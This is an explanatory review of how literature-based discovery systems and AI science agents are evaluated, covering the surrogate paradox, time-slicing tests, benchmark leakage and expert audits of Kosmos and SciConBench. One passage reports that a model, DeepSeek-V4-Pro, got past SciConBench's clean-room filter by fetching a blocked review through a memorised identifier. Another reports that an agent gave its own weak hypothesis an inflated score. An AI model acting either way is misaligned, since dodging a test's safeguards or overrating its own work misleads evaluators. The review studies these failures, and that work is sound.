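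When a result is measured can matter as much. In one trial that Fleming and Powers discuss, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored good blood flow after 60 minutes in 51% of heart attack patients, against 37% for an older drug, alteplase. A trial in 15,000 patients then found no survival advantage, with 7.43% dying within 30 days on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. When researchers looked again at the first trial, they saw that fewer patients had good blood flow at 30 minutes on reteplase than on alteplase (27% against 39%).

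A drug can raise the average level of B and still reduce recovery, even when patients with more B do at least as well as those with less. The average doesn't show how many patients reach the level that helps. Jiang and colleagues construct an example with no confounder and no side effect, in which B has three levels. Patients at level 0 or 1 recover 10% of the time, and patients at level 2 recover 90% of the time. Without treatment, 60% of patients are at level 0 and 40% at level 2, so the average level is 0.8 and 42% recover. A drug that moves everyone to level 1 raises the average to 1.0, but recovery falls to 10% because no one remains at level 2.

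### The surrogate paradox and the CAST trial

A surrogate is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The surrogate corresponds to B in the ABC model.

The best-known case involves encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeat. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats of the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) were more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed they would prevent sudden deaths. Fleming and Powers report that over a quarter of a million US patients a year received them.

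The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the conclusion. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs to see whether the extra beats subsided. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 patients (75%) whose arrhythmia a drug had suppressed, either to stay on that drug or to take a placebo. The first premise had therefore held for every patient in the comparison.

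After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on active drugs and 95% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 20 patients treated.

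If the extra beats had only been a marker of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have done nothing. For more patients to die, the drugs must have caused harm in some other way:

fewer extra beats ← drug → unidentified harm → death

Fleming and Powers also consider such an off-target effect the likely explanation. An example from Jiang and colleagues, scaled here to 100 invented patients, has the same structure:

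| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| High B | 15 of 30 recover | 12 of 20 recover |
| Low B | 8 of 20 recover | 15 of 30 recover |
| All patients | 23 of 50 recover (46%) | 27 of 50 recover (54%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with high B from 40% to 60%. Patients with high B recover more often than those with low B (27 of 50 against 23 of 50). But at either level of B, treated patients are 10 percentage points less likely to recover than untreated ones. In a simple additive case like this one,

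effect of A on C = direct effect of A + (effect of A on B × effect of B on C)

which here is −10 + (0.2 × 10) = −8 percentage points. The ABC model uses only the part in brackets.

An overseer could have a randomized trial supporting each premise and still be wrong about the link. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the surrogate paradox can occur even when A really raises B on average and B really raises C on average.

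### When a chain does carry an effect

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. If higher values of B and C are better, they are:

1. Among treated patients, and separately among untreated patients, those with higher B tend to have higher C.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of B upward, so that for any level, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients exceed it.
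3. Among patients with the same B, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

These conditions are enough because we can split the treatment's effect into two steps. First, the treatment raises B but leaves the relationship between B and C as it was in untreated patients. The first two conditions ensure that this does not make C worse. Then the relationship changes to the one found in treated patients, and the third condition ensures that this does not make C worse either.

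The drug that moved everyone to level 1 fails the second condition, because it raised the average but left nobody at level 2. The third condition rules out harmful side effects and most markers. For example, a woman whose CD4 count rose to 500 because of interleukin-2 carries more virus than an untreated woman whose count is naturally 500, so her infant is at greater risk.

The third condition is also the hardest to check from separate papers, because checking it requires a study that measured A, B and C in the same patients. Such a study could have estimated the effect of A on C directly. Hsiao and colleagues point out that even after researchers confirm the conditions in one study, they must assume that the relationship between B and C stays the same in the next. For a candidate link, there usually isn't a study that has confirmed the conditions even once. The conditions are also stricter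 than they need to be, since a treatment can fail one of them and still help patients.

An overseer therefore has to rely on judgment or on evidence from similar treatments. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed to guide that judgment. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses B? Might confounding explain the association between B and C? Might the treatment change B in some people while B affects C in others? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the chain deserves more confidence.

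Blood pressure is a good example of what the second approach can require. Fleming and Powers describe an overview of randomized trials, with 500,000 patients in total, that examined separately whether each class of blood pressure drug prevented cardiovascular disease. Lower blood pressure predicted a reduction in strokes very well, in heart attacks less well, and in heart failure poorly. Even here, the same B supports some Cs much better than others. Success with one class of drug also does not carry over to a new one. Researchers had good evidence from statins that improving cholesterol levels protects the heart, but torcetrapib, a different kind of drug, improved cholesterol levels and increased deaths, possibly because it raised blood pressure.

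If an earlier study measured both B and C, statisticians can test how fragile the inference is. Hsiao and colleagues estimate the curve relating B to C in that study, generate many altered versions of it, and apply each one to the B values from a new study. The share of versions in which the treatment does harm is an estimate of the risk of the paradox. If only very different curves produce harm, the inference is fairly robust. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends the method to several earlier studies. However, the estimate depends on which alterations the analyst considers plausible, and there is little evidence for judging that when the link is between fields that have never shared a study.

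Chaining two findings together can lead to a correct conclusion. Jiang and colleagues tested this with data from a randomized trial of job-search workshops for 1,801 unemployed people. They split the data in half and pretended that one half had recorded only the workshops and participants' confidence in looking for work, and the other half only confidence and symptoms of depression. The workshops raised confidence, and more confident people had fewer symptoms. In the full data, people assigned to the workshops did have fewer symptoms, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.17), although both premises had been. They also had to assume that the workshops did no harm apart from their effect on confidence, which they checked using the full data.

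### Why many papers can share one error

An overseer might hope that a premise with 25 papers behind it is safe. Replication does protect against chance findings, because random errors differ from study to study and tend to cancel out. A shared confounder pushes every study in the same direction:

average result = true effect + shared bias + random error

Pooling studies that share a confounder can make a false conclusion look much more certain. Suppose that B has no effect on C, but the same confounder adds 0.2 to the estimate in every study, and each study has a standard error of 0.2. A single study would typically find an effect one standard error from zero, which is unremarkable. Pooling 25 such studies reduces the standard error to 0.04 but leaves the estimate at 0.2, which is now five standard errors from zero. A result that extreme would arise by chance less than once in a million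 times.

This limits the argument by Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens that each successful replication makes a finding more likely to be true. It also affects systems that give more weight to relations that many papers report, and systems that rank links by their number of Bs. Ten blood values that all worsen as a disease progresses can supply ten Bs, but a treatment could correct all ten without slowing the disease.

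Studies with different weaknesses are more useful than more studies of the same kind. If people who take a supplement are healthier to begin with, another survey of supplement users will probably overstate its benefit again, while a trial that assigns the supplement at random will avoid that error. Mendelian randomization can also help by using inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, as can negative controls, which look for an effect where none should exist.

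### Adding context and direction to the ABC model

Some developers have tried to remove mismatched chains automatically. In *A context-based ABC model for literature-based discovery*, Kim and Song (2019) extracted the cell type, drug, disease and organism that a sentence gives as the setting for each relation. Their system joins an A–B relation to a B–C relation only if the settings match. They applied it to 214,621 abstracts on neurodegenerative diseases, looking for Bs that link the genes within each of two pairs already known to interact. Three experts judged whether each B was relevant.

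| Gene pair | Relevant Bs, using co-occurrence | Relevant Bs, using matched context |
|---|---|---|
| APOE and MAPT (Alzheimer's disease) | 45 of 166 (27%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| FUS and TARDBP (motor neuron disease) | 15 of 68 (22%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

The gain in precision is large, but for the first pair the system found only 5 Bs where co-occurrence had found 45 relevant ones, mainly because most sentences don't mention a setting. Applying an abstract's settings to all of its sentences raised this to 20 Bs, 14 of them relevant. For the second pair, it gave 8 Bs, 7 of them relevant, which was one fewer relevant B than before.

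Two pairs of genes are a small test, and the system may not have removed much mismatch. All 19 matched paths between APOE and MAPT agreed on a disease or a "drug" such as glucose. None agreed on cell type or organism, although Kim and Song consider organism the most important element. The system ignores any element a sentence leaves out, so it can still join a finding in mice to a finding in people.

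The experts were also judging relevance rather than causation. They accepted the gene C9orf72 as a B linking APOE and MAPT partly because one paper found that it was a stronger determinant of cognitive impairment in motor neuron disease than APOE was, and another found mutations in both C9orf72 and MAPT in families with a form of dementia. Neither finding suggests that APOE affects MAPT through C9orf72.

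An earlier attempt improved results much less. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering context-specific relationships from biological literature by using multi-level context terms*, compared all the medical terms around each premise in 77,711 abstracts on Alzheimer's disease and kept chains whose surrounding terms were similar. The version that also counted how often each relation appeared did better than the plain ABC model, but the two shared 8 of their 10 highest-ranked links. Its precision was about 19% against one database of known drug–disease links and at most 1% against a much smaller one, so the choice of database affected measured precision far more than the use of context did.

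Other systems use the direction of each relation to look for a specified pattern, such as a drug that lowers something the disease raises. Preiss and colleagues note that such patterns have proved useful for finding new uses for drugs, where the relations are well defined, but that it is unclear whether they suit more open-ended searches. Using the direction stated in a sentence excludes drugs that change B the wrong way, but it doesn't establish that B causes C, since researchers also write "raises the risk of" about markers.

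Neither refinement would have stopped the inference that CAST overturned. The drugs reduced the extra beats, the extra beats were associated with more sudden deaths, and both findings concerned people who had survived a heart attack. The argument lacked information about the drugs' other effects on those patients, which a search for connections through arrhythmia would not have covered.

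## Tests against later publications

The cheapest way to investigate how often a particular system's proposals are false is to give it only old papers and check whether later papers report the links it proposes. Developers need no patients or laboratory for this, and they can score thousands of proposals at once.

### Repeating Swanson's discoveries

For decades, developers have mostly tested their systems on discoveries that Swanson had already made. To repeat the fish oil discovery, they load papers from before 1986, enter "Raynaud's disease" and check how high fish oil ranks in the results. Thilakaratne and colleagues reviewed 176 papers and found this to be by far the most common kind of evaluation.

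A good result shows that the software can find one link its developers already knew about, but it doesn't test the rest of the list. If fish oil ranks fifth among 5,000 candidates, the other 4,999 could all be false.

Because developers know the answer in advance, they can also adjust a stop list or a threshold until the right terms rank highest. A system tuned this way may do badly on anything else. Thilakaratne and colleagues cite Arrowsmith's failure to find the connection between arginine and somatomedin C as evidence that this happened. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, points out that nobody would accept a clinical study of a few patients as conclusive, yet the field has relied on the same few discoveries for three decades. Swanson himself had Raynaud's disease and migraine, so personal interest may have contributed to discoveries that the field credits to the method.

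A system can also pass for a bad reason, as in the run that connected Raynaud's disease to fish oil through "patient". In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) tried to repeat seven published discoveries with SemRep. When they merged synonyms, the only terms linking Raynaud's disease to fish oil were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Filtering by concept category rightly removed both, so the better version of the system failed the test.

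The developers of *LION LBD*, a system for cancer research, assembled new test cases from cancer journals because they considered Swanson's discoveries too few, somewhat dated and not relevant to cancer. Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*, used five of these cases along with five of Swanson's. For each case, they gave their system only papers from at least five years before the discovery. In open discovery, their best neural networks did two to three times better than LION LBD's methods. Because ten cases make a small test, they also ran a larger one using time slicing. The advantage there fell to just under two times.

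### Time slicing, step by step

Time slicing replaces a handful of famous discoveries with every link that first appears after a cut-off date. Hristovski and colleagues introduced it in 2001, and Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt developed it into a general method in 2009. It has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and a set of starting terms.
2. Give the system only papers from before that date, and have it propose and rank new links.
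3. Collect the links that appear in later papers but in no earlier one. These form the answer set.
4. Count each proposal as correct if it is in the answer set, and as wrong if it isn't.
5. Calculate precision (the share of proposals that are in the answer set) and recall (the share of the answer set that the system proposed).

Few users will read a whole list, so developers often report precision for only the top 10 or 100 proposals. The choice of date also affects the score, because a system gets no credit for a link that researchers publish after the test period ends.

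Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt used 100 starting terms, which let them compare systems on the same questions. *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes*, a later paper on cardiac arrest, cites their comparison when it lists Arrowsmith's simple ranking by number of distinct B terms among the best performers.

Time slicing allows much larger tests. Preiss and Stevenson used a cut-off in 2005 and got an answer set of 1,193,495 pairs of concepts, compared with the seven discoveries in their other test.

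### What a match with a later paper means

Many of those pairs may be worthless, depending on what counts as a link. *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* explains that if two terms only have to appear in the same paper, the answer set will include most real discoveries but also a great deal of noise. Moreau found that MEDLINE papers mention Ebola virus together with professional burnout, and Alzheimer's disease together with "elderly". A system that predicted either pair would get credit for a discovery. Preiss and colleagues add that such an answer set rewards systems for the number of links they propose rather than the quality.

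Testing by co-occurrence also counts failed predictions as successes, since a trial that finds a proposed drug useless still mentions both the drug and the disease. Stricter answer sets avoid this mistake. Crichton and colleagues, for example, used interactions that curators had taken from peer-reviewed papers. But the papers they draw on can still be wrong, for any of the reasons that make published premises unreliable.

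The test is just as likely to make the opposite error, counting a true link as false because nobody studied it before the test ended. Katukuri, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, used the same rule to train their system, labeling a pair of concepts "negative" if no paper in the later period mentioned both. Such errors are a particular problem for literature-based discovery, whose purpose is to find links that researchers would otherwise overlook.

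False published findings raise measured precision, while true connections that nobody has studied lower it. Suppose later papers report 20 of a system's 100 proposals, so its measured precision is 20%. If 5 of those 20 are false and 15 of the other 80 are true but unstudied, the real precision is 30%. If 12 of the 20 are false and only 2 of the other 80 are true, it is 10%.

A system can also do well by predicting what scientists will write about. One measure Katukuri and colleagues gave their system was the overlap between researchers who had written about A and those who had written about C, because people who know both subjects may connect them. Another multiplied the number of concepts already linked to A by the number linked to C. Insulin and breast cancer would score highly on that measure whether or not a new claim about them was true. Both measures are sensible ways to forecast publications,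 but neither is evidence that A affects C.

### Important links and easy ones

Developers have tried to give more weight to important links. *Dyport* (Tyagin and Safro, 2023) describes an earlier test by the group behind MOLIERE, a system that ranks candidate links using a large graph built from papers. The group took pairs of concepts from SemRep statements and kept those that first appeared after the cut-off in papers with more than 100 citations. Systems then had to rank these pairs above others. The answer set still contained SemRep's reading errors, and it favored links from soon after the cut-off because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

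For their benchmark, Tyagin and Safro accepted a link only if the two concepts appeared together in an abstract and a curated database also connected them. They trained several systems on papers from before 2016 and tested them on links that first appeared in 2016. They used data up to 2022 to rate each link's importance, averaging its rank on several measures. These included citations, how much the link helped to predict further links, and how little the two concepts had in common beforehand.

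The systems tended to do worst on the most important third of the links. The gap was especially large for systems that did well overall, such as DistMult. A high average can therefore come mainly from links that few people needed help to find. Every system's performance also declined as the test moved from links published in 2016 to those published in 2022. A link that is important in this sense may still be false, because false claims can also attract citations and further research.

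### How the wrong answers change the score

To test whether a system can tell real links from others, developers need wrong answers, usually called negatives. The easiest method is to pair concepts at random, but a system could reject a random pair, such as a rare enzyme and an unrelated skin condition, just because both are obscure. Tyagin and Safro made the task harder by replacing one concept in each real link with another of the same type, such as one drug with another, to create ten negatives per link. This prevents a system from succeeding by recognizing types, although the replacement may still be less studied than the original.

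Each system's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen negative, a measure called the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adding more negatives of the same kind lowers precision, the share of accepted links that are real, but doesn't change the AUC. The AUC therefore can't show how many accepted links are false.

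Consider an invented system that accepts 80% of real links, 2% of random pairs, and 20% of plausible pairs, meaning well-studied concepts of suitable types. A developer tests it on 1,000 real links:

| Negatives for each real link | Real links accepted | Negatives accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random pair | 800 | 20 | 98% |
| 1 plausible pair | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 10 plausible pairs | 800 | 2,000 | 29% |
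| 100 plausible pairs | 800 | 20,000 | 4% |

The system is the same in every row. The last row is closest to an open search, since only about 0.6% of the candidates that Preiss and colleagues generated from SemRep statements appeared in later papers. If a developer reports 98% precision on a balanced test with random negatives, 24 out of 25 connections the system proposes in use may be wrong.

### Links that were already in print

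A correct prediction isn't a discovery if an earlier paper had already made the connection. In a 2007 letter, Ronald Kostoff argued that three discoveries claimed in a 2006 paper by Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt were not new. Moreau accepts the criticism, but notes that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt had studied the three cases in detail and that reviewers had presumably checked them.

The problem may extend to the field's standard test cases. Before repeating the seven discoveries they tested, Preiss and Stevenson had to remove earlier papers that directly linked the two concepts. They removed 27 for arginine and somatomedin C, 25 for estrogen and Alzheimer's disease, 6 for indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease, and 1 for schizophrenia and a phospholipase. The other three discoveries, including fish oil, had none.

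A connection may still count as a discovery even if an earlier paper mentions both terms. Preiss and Stevenson explain that two terms can appear in the same title even when the paper reports no relationship between them. Swanson came to value links that a few papers had mentioned but everyone else had neglected, an idea known as "literature-based resurrection". Moreau thinks people in different fields may disagree about what counts as a discovery, so each field may need its own benchmark.

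An overseer may welcome an earlier paper, because it can contain direct evidence about A and C. But the system shouldn't get credit for predicting the link. The same issue arises with earlier papers on vorinostat, a cancer drug that an AI system proposed for liver scarring.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the answer to a test question is in a system's training data or search results. Preventing it used to be fairly simple, because a program like Arrowsmith uses only the papers in its database, and a developer can delete those published after the cut-off.

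A language model may have learned the later papers in training, and a developer can't easily delete them from the model. If it proposes a link from one of those papers, nobody can tell from the answer whether it inferred the link or reproduced it from the paper. Instructing the model to ignore anything published after a cut-off date, such as the end of 2019, doesn't solve this, because it can't reliably sort what it learned by publication date. Developers can use a model whose training data ended before the cut-off, but then they are testing an old model. That model may still have seen the link in a preprint or conference abstract published months before the journal article.

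An agent that can search the web may also find the later paper itself. SciConBench, a benchmark of AI-written syntheses, uses clean-room testing meant to reduce this risk. A knowledge graph can leak the answer too if its builders added relations after the cut-off. An overseer therefore needs to know when the model's training data ends, the date of the latest document it could search, and when each answer was first published.

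### Tests of language-model systems

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a benchmark called TruthHypo. From relations that software had extracted from papers, they kept those that first appeared in 2024 or later and that more than one paper reported. The models had training data from before 2024, and they could search only papers from before 2023. Each of the 2,024 questions named two things, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model had to say whether more of one goes with more of the other, with less of it, or whether the two are unrelated.

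The best model, GPT-4o, answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory and 67% when given a knowledge graph and retrieved papers. Both scores were well above the 41% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer for each type of question. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 40% to 45%, about the same as that baseline.

Xiong and colleagues also scored how well the models detected that a relation existed, ignoring its direction. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Two-thirds of the questions had a real relation, so a program that always answered "related" would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80%. Without the graph or papers, GPT-4o did no better than this overall, scoring 81% on chemicals and genes, 75% on diseases and genes, and 72% on pairs of genes. With them, its scores rose to between 83% and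 90%.

Some of the "no relation" answers may also turn out to be wrong, because Xiong and colleagues drew them from pairs with no direct relation in the existing database.

A result from Xiong and colleagues is more useful for checking individual claims. They split each model's reasoning into separate statements and had a language model check whether published papers or the graph supported them. For questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall, but 73% of the time when the check found support for more than 80% of its statements. Even with that much support, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

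*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher accuracy on questions from the same benchmark. Its system, BioDisco, uses several language-model agents to search papers and a knowledge graph, and to write, criticize and revise a hypothesis. On 300 TruthHypo questions, the system's hypotheses gave the right direction for 90% of chemical–gene pairs, 82% of disease–gene pairs and 83% of gene pairs.

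These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 67%. Ke and colleagues left out every question whose answer was "no relation", because they designed BioDisco to propose relationships and not to rule them out. That left two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time, and no question tested whether the system would propose a link where none exists. BioDisco may also have had access to some of the answers, which came from papers published from 2024 on. It could search PubMed up to December 2024, and the model it normally uses, GPT-4.1, has training data up to June 2024.

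In another test, Ke and colleagues controlled the dates better. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, and limited searches to papers up to December 2022. They then compared BioDisco's hypotheses with 134 that researchers published in August 2023. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the median similarity was 0.68, while published hypotheses on unrelated topics had a median similarity of 0.34 to each other.

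The comparison with pairs of unrelated hypotheses is too easy to beat. BioDisco received the background to each published hypothesis, so its output should resemble that hypothesis more than two unrelated ones resemble each other. A better baseline would have been how closely a plain restatement of the background resembles the published hypothesis. Similarity in wording and topic is also weak evidence that two hypotheses agree on the direction of an effect, since "the drug raises the protein" and "the drug lowers the protein" share nearly every word. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, matching future papers is a poor measure of a system's quality, because a good hypothesis can be worth proposing even if researchers later disprove it.

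*BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether searching and self-criticism help an agent. The test used 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in highly ranked journals in 2024. The agent had a database of earlier papers, and for each relation it had to choose among types such as "treat", "cause" and "interact".

| Method, all using GPT-4o-mini | Relations that matched the later paper |
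|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 36.7% |
| Relevant articles supplied to the model | 43.4% |
| Best of eight agent versions | 38.4% |
| Worst of eight agent versions | 17.5% |

The best agent matched three more relations than the model without search, and simply supplying articles worked better than either. With 177 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

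The best agent and the model without search both chose causal relations too often, especially over weaker ones such as "interact", which is dangerous in medicine. The agent also sometimes scored its own hypotheses too highly. In one example, it proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found no paper connecting the two. It then retrieved general papers on heavy metals and oxidative stress, including one on a worm and one on an alga, and gave its hypothesis 75 out of 100.

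TruthHypo and BioVerge also supply the pair of concepts. In an open search, most of the work is choosing the right pair from millions. Viviers and colleagues left more of that work to their nanomedicine system by giving it broad questions, such as how to make mRNA vaccines protect people for longer. The system wrote research ideas using only papers published up to the end of 2019. When a paper's date was incomplete, they assumed the latest possible date, and they removed later papers that closely duplicated earlier ones. They then searched with each idea and checked whether a particular paper from 2020 to 2025 appeared in the top ten results.

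The system succeeded in 21 of 195 tasks (10.8%). In another 54 (27.7%), a paper from before 2020 already matched the idea closely, which is Kostoff's problem again. In 119 (61%), the idea matched only a different later paper. Viviers and colleagues think this shows that the system often reached the right area of research, but it may mean only that the idea was on topic.

Even 10.8% is an upper limit. The system wrote several ideas for each task, and Viviers and colleagues kept the one closest to the target paper, which a real user could not do. Among the ideas they set aside, 3.6% succeeded. They guarded against leakage mainly by freezing the collection of papers the system could look up, but this does not control what its language model learned in training. Models capable of this work have training data from well after 2019, so some of the 21 successes may have come from memorized training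 data.

The results also varied by topic, and not in the way a funder would hope:

| Topic | Tasks in which the idea found the target paper | Average importance, as rated by human readers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Biosensing | 27.1% | 1.9 |
| Combining protein and nucleic acid payloads | 14.0% | 2.7 |
| Antimicrobial coatings | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| Vaccines | 0% | 2.8 |

Readers gave the lowest ratings to the topic with the most successful predictions. Hindsight may explain part of this, since an idea can seem ordinary once others have published it. Four topics are also too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with Tyagin and Safro's finding that important links are harder to predict.

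Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests, but they are harder to test fairly because their training data almost certainly include the 2024 papers that supply the answers to TruthHypo and BioVerge. Yang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly to avoid this problem, and plan to keep adding newer questions. Viviers and colleagues think the strongest test would be to record a system's proposals now, have experts choose a few, and follow those through experiments. The system could not have had access to the results, and the experiments would test whether the links are real, instead of whether somebody published them.

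## Expert audits of AI syntheses

A match with a later paper shows that somebody published the link, but not whether the system had a good argument for it. An expert can examine the argument by reading the sources or repeating the analysis. Three recent audits quantified what experts find when they do this, each covering a different part of the argument.

### Facts and inferences in Kosmos reports

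Kosmos is an AI agent from Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-off of FutureHouse, which developed Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. It spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or analysis code. Kosmos reads 1,500 papers in an average run, far more than anyone checking the report will read.

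In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three reports was accurate. Data-analysis statements give the result of a calculation on the dataset. Literature statements describe what published papers found. Synthesis statements interpret such findings, so they come closest to inferring a candidate link from two premises.

The published results are percentages, but only one set of counts fits them and adds up to 102:

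| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from little more than a third to more than three-quarters. The uncertainty is even larger because the developer chose the three reports as representative, and statements from the same report share a dataset and possibly its errors. Synthesis statements still seem less reliable than the other two types. If all three types were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

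The experts checked data-analysis statements by repeating the analysis themselves and literature statements by searching for supporting papers. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept them from simply following its reasoning, but it also meant that a literature statement counted as accurate if any paper supported it, even if the cited one didn't. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often Kosmos's citations support its text.

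Experts were told to assume that the findings behind a synthesis statement were correct and to judge only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from them. The 57.9% therefore measures only how often the inference was reasonable. If a synthesis statement rests on one data-analysis statement and one literature statement, and errors in the three are independent, the chance that both findings are accurate and the inference is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. Even a reasonable inference from accurate findings may be false.

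Two of the rejected statements, both from a report on mice with cooled brains, show how different the errors can be. In the first, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between carnosine (a small molecule found in the brain) and a type of membrane fat. The real correlation was weak and not statistically significant. An expert who repeated the analysis concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the report.

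The other error was visible in the reported numbers. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in similar mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation to cold. The expert pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that a change this small might not affect the membranes.

If an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the evaluation team clarified it and asked again. This probably made the verdicts more reliable, but an ordinary user checking a real report has to work with the original wording.

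Reports contain many claims, so even a modest error rate matters. An average report has three or four "discovery narratives" with about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims in each narrative would be wrong. If errors were independent, only about one narrative in 300 would be error-free.

The developer ran this audit on its own product, which it sells for $200 a run. Mitchener and colleagues call the evaluators independent, but they also credit ten of their own co-authors with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output and don't say whether that work included this audit. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate". That figure covers all 102 statements, most of which report a calculation or an earlier finding. For the statements that most people would call conclusions, the figure is 57.9%.

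The developers published the lower figure and offered an explanation. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and report that evaluators found some of its claims too strong. Rodriques and Hinks add that longer runs are more likely to pursue spurious correlations. An overseer should therefore not assume that a report is more reliable because the system ran longer.

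### Summarizing the evidence on one question

A premise such as "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" may summarize dozens of studies that partly disagree. An agent that summarizes these studies badly starts from a false premise, even if its later reasoning is good. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, which introduced the benchmark SciConBench.

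Researchers have already studied each SciConBench question directly, and the agent has to find those studies and combine them. The task doesn't include proposing hidden links, so the scores don't measure how often candidate links are true, but they do suggest how far an overseer can trust an agent's account of each premise.

The questions come from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a conclusion. Jung and colleagues turned each review's objectives into a question and used its conclusion as the reference answer. By October 2026 the collection had 9,214 questions. The main test used 268 reviews that came out after the original models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorized them.

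#### The clean room

An agent with web access could still find the review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues built a filter, which they call a clean room, between the agent and its search tools. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's websites, have "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, or were published after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

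Jung and colleagues checked a sample of 150 search results and pages by hand and found that the filter caught 97% of leaks on average. It removed every copy of the target reviews, and the leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage. But one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the filter by using a review's identifier, which it had memorized, to fetch the article from a database. The researchers then blocked this route. The filter can also miss an earlier edition of a review if it had a different title.

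All the systems did worse in the clean room. The best of the original systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could reach the reviews and 0.337 when it couldn't.

#### Atomic facts and factual F1

To score a conclusion, software splits it into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. "The drug reduced pain but increased nausea" would become two facts. A language model then labels each fact as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither. The score combines two measures:

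factual precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

factual recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the agent's answer covers

Factual F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent's answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2. Factual precision is the share supported (0.5) times the share not contradicted (0.9), which is 0.45. If the answer covers 4 of the 10 facts in the review's conclusion, factual recall is 0.4. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is then about 0.42. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't get a high score by writing one safe sentence or by listing everything it found.

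Factual precision compares sentences with a review. It does not measure the precision of a set of candidate links, which is the share of those links that are true.

| System | Could it reach the Cochrane reviews? | Factual precision | Factual recall | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Yes | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| o3-deep-research | No | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | No | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
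| deepseek-v4.1-flash | No | 0.284 | 0.463 | 0.324 |
| claude-opus-5.5 | No | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |

(The F1 column averages the scores for individual reviews, so it differs slightly from the F1 of the averages beside it.)

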